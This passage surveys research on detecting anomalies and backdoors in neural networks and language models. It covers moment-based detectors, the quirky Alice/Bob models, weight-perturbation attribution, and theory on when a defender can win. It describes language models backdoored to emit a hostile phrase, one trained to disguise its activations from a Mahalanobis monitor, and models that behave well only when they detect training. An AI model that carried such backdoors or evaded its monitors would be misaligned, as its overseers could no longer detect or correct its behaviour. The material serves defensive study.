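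In principle, a number of samples proportional to n is enough, but the known methods that need so few samples search essentially all directions, which takes exponential time. A fast method works with about n^(k/2) samples. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that low-degree sum-of-squares can't do much better. With fewer than n^((1−η)k/2) samples, for a small constant η, it fails at any degree that grows more slowly than √(η log n / log log n). The proof uses pseudo-calibration and requires that the higher moments of A aren't too large and that no low-degree polynomial is almost always close to 0 under A. The second condition excludes distributions on a few exact values, for which lattice methods can find the direction quickly.

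Suppose ordinary activations follow a standard normal distribution after rescaling, and anomalous runs differ only in one direction, where their values cluster near +1 and −1. If the mean and variance match and the clusters are symmetric, the first difference is in the fourth moment, so k = 4. The degree-1 and degree-2 scores depend only on R, which is about 512 for both kinds of run if there are n = 512 activations, so neither score can pick out the anomalous runs. Even with a whole batch of anomalous runs, the analyst would need about n^(k/2) of them, which is about 262,000, or about 134 million if the first difference were in the sixth moment.

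These numbers describe the scaling of known fast methods and don't follow from the theorem for a network of this size. For n = 512, √(log n / log log n) is less than 2, so the theorem gives no useful degree. The theorem also concerns finding a direction from many samples, not scoring one run. An analyst who could read the direction from the weights would need far fewer samples, because they would only have to compare the runs along that direction.

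One of the paper's corollaries concerns data that form two Gaussian clusters with the same unknown covariance, as activations from a mix of normal and anomalous runs might. Low-degree sum-of-squares needs nearly n² samples to separate the clusters in the worst case, although a number proportional to n is enough in principle. Trusted runs make this easier because we can estimate the covariance from them. If we then rescale the data by it, a second cluster appears as a direction with extra variance.

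### Quirky language models

Most tests of moment-based detectors on language models use "quirky" models, which come from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). These models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice but follow a faulty rule when it contains Bob. In addition problems, for example, the faulty rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so the model answers 36 for 12 + 14. The paper's detector fitted a Gaussian to the outputs of probes at every layer on easy questions with Alice in the prompt. It then used Mahalanobis distance to tell hard questions with Bob in the prompt from hard questions with Alice.

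A detector could do well on this test just by recognising the name Alice. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) therefore used 16 names for each character. Their trusted runs used the easiest quarter of the questions and four of the Alice-like names. The test runs used the hardest quarter and the other twelve names for each character. With Mistral 7B, the extra names either worsened detection or failed to improve it on every task except modular addition.

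They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous run scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance. These are averages over tasks for some of the detectors:

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance of activations | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Local outlier factor of activations | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Local outlier factor of attribution effects | 0.85 | 0.73 |
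| Quantum entropy, using all test runs | 0.94 | 0.79 |

The local outlier factor compares the density of trusted runs around a test run with their density around its neighbours. Attribution effects estimate how much replacing part of the network's activations with their average would change the answer. The "quantum entropy" detector rescales the whole test batch by the trusted covariance and gives extra weight to the direction with the most remaining variance. Its better results fit the idea that anomalies are easier to find in the moments of a batch than in a single run, but unlike the other three, it also had access to unlabelled test data.

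The averages combine very different results across tasks. On Llama, the mean AUROC was at least 0.89 for each of the five arithmetic tasks, but only 0.53 for judging the sentiment of a text, even though the model had learned both characters' behaviour. The best detector on that task reached 0.74. Detection on Llama was also near chance for a task about city populations, but that test was unusually hard because nearly all the correct answers changed from "true" on easy questions to "false" on hard ones.

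Different detectors tended to succeed on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, the results for Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and at 0.60 with those for attribution effects. Johnston and colleagues also divided the squared distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, from Johnston and Belrose's research group, also reports that the distance between the two averages explained performance well, and that Llama's activations separated the characters less than Mistral's did.

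These detectors therefore worked mainly when an anomaly shifted the mean. More elaborate features didn't solve the problem. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* found that none of its attribution-based methods consistently beat methods that use only activations. Johnston and colleagues didn't test the degree-2 score, so their results don't show whether the failures came from using too few moments or from activations that contain too little information about the anomaly.

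### Perturbing the weights instead

Keenan and colleagues used losses instead of activations. Their method starts from the trained weights and makes a long series of small random changes to them while keeping the network good at its normal task. After each change, it records the loss on every run, which here measures how far the network's answer has moved from its original one. If two runs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. The detector flags a run whose losses correlate weakly with those of the trusted runs.

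This method also uses second moments, but of losses across altered copies of the network instead of activations across inputs. Near the trained weights, the covariance of two losses depends mainly on their gradients in "flat" directions, in which changing the weights hardly affects normal behaviour. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must lie mostly in flat directions, since otherwise it would damage the network's ordinary accuracy. They checked this on a small image classifier with about 12,500 weights. The 208 directions with the most curvature contained 90 per cent of the squared gradient for clean inputs, but it took 1,605 directions to contain the same share for backdoored inputs.

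They then planted several backdoors in language models, each of which made the model reply with a fixed hostile phrase. These are the AUROC values at the end of training:

| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| A software engineer's biography, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
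| A fixed tag with disguised activations, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last row is the most relevant to moments. During training, the researchers penalised the model whenever a Mahalanobis detector could tell triggered runs from clean ones. The model learned to keep the backdoor while making its activations look more normal to that detector. A detector that tracks how each run's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer still reached 0.910, so matching the means and covariances did not hide every difference between triggered and clean runs. Functional attribution scored perfectly, but the researchers did not train the model to evade it, so the score doesn't show that the method would withstand an attack aimed at it.

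Keenan and colleagues rated defences for image classifiers from 0 to 1, with higher ratings for blocking more attacks and losing less accuracy. Their best method for scoring images one at a time averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. When only 0.1 per cent of the training images contained the trigger, the ratings fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

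Functional attribution also detected Bob's addition problems perfectly, but its test was much easier than Johnston and colleagues' because the trusted and test questions were equally difficult and the method could compare all the test runs with one another. Several activation-based detectors had reached 1.000 on addition even in the harder setting.

The method took about 12 seconds per run on Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster detector to choose which runs to examine more closely. Detection also got gradually worse as more of the trusted data was contaminated. In one image experiment, the AUROC of one version fell from 0.997 to 0.878 when 5 per cent of the trusted images contained the trigger. The robust estimates described above address the same problem for means, but nobody seems to have combined them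 with this method.

### When a defender can win

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies what any detector could achieve. In the paper's game, an attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function from a known class. The trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker replaces the function with another from the same class that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which.

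With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of answers. To win, the defender learns the function again from a small random sample, which probably misses the altered inputs, and predicts the answer on the input in question. The defender repeats this many times and flags the input if most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer. A defender can therefore protect any class that an efficient algorithm can learn.

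For general circuits, however, standard cryptographic assumptions imply that an attacker can hide a backdoor so well that no efficient detector does noticeably better than guessing.

Some classes allow a much faster defence based on how the function reaches its answer. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches a final answer, called a leaf. If each test checks a different random bit, a leaf 30 tests deep receives about one input in a billion. A small tree has few leaves, so random inputs rarely reach a very deep one, and the defender can flag any input that does. This takes one evaluation of the tree and no trusted runs.

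The theory assumes a random trigger. Christiano and colleagues point out that this assumption may not hold for a model that learns by itself to behave well only when it detects that it is in training, because nothing makes the inputs on which it misbehaves random. They hope defences based on a model's mechanism will transfer better to this case than defences based on relearning the function.

They also give an example, found by Thomas Read, in which a simple defence of this kind fails. The original function of n input bits is 1 when the last two bits are both 1. The altered function is also 1 on one more input, the trigger, in which every bit except the last is 1. Read wrote the altered function as a chain of AND and OR gates in which every gate receives each possible pair of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so checking the gates one at a time finds nothing rare, even on the trigger.

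A moment matrix over all the gates does reveal the trigger. One gate in the chain computes the original function, so subtracting that gate's value from the output gives 1 on the trigger and 0 on every other input. This difference is a degree-1 polynomial in the gates' values, and its average square is 2^−n, so with exact moments the trigger's degree-1 score is at least 2^n. For 20 input bits this is about a million, while the average score is at most 55. This calculation is an inference from the example. Christiano and colleagues instead suggest rewriting the formula before checking its gates.

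The analyst can use this idea without exact moments. The trigger probably won't appear among the trusted runs, so the difference will be 0 on all of them, and M won't be invertible. The analyst can flag any run that breaks a linear relation that held on every trusted run. If there are s monomials and N trusted runs, a new normal run breaks such a relation with probability at most s/(N + 1), because at most s of the N + 1 runs can lie outside the span of the others. With 55 monomials, 5,500 trusted runs keep the rate of false alarms below 1 per cent. An attacker could write the function so that no linear combination of gates isolates the trigger, and the analyst would then need a higher degree or a different method.
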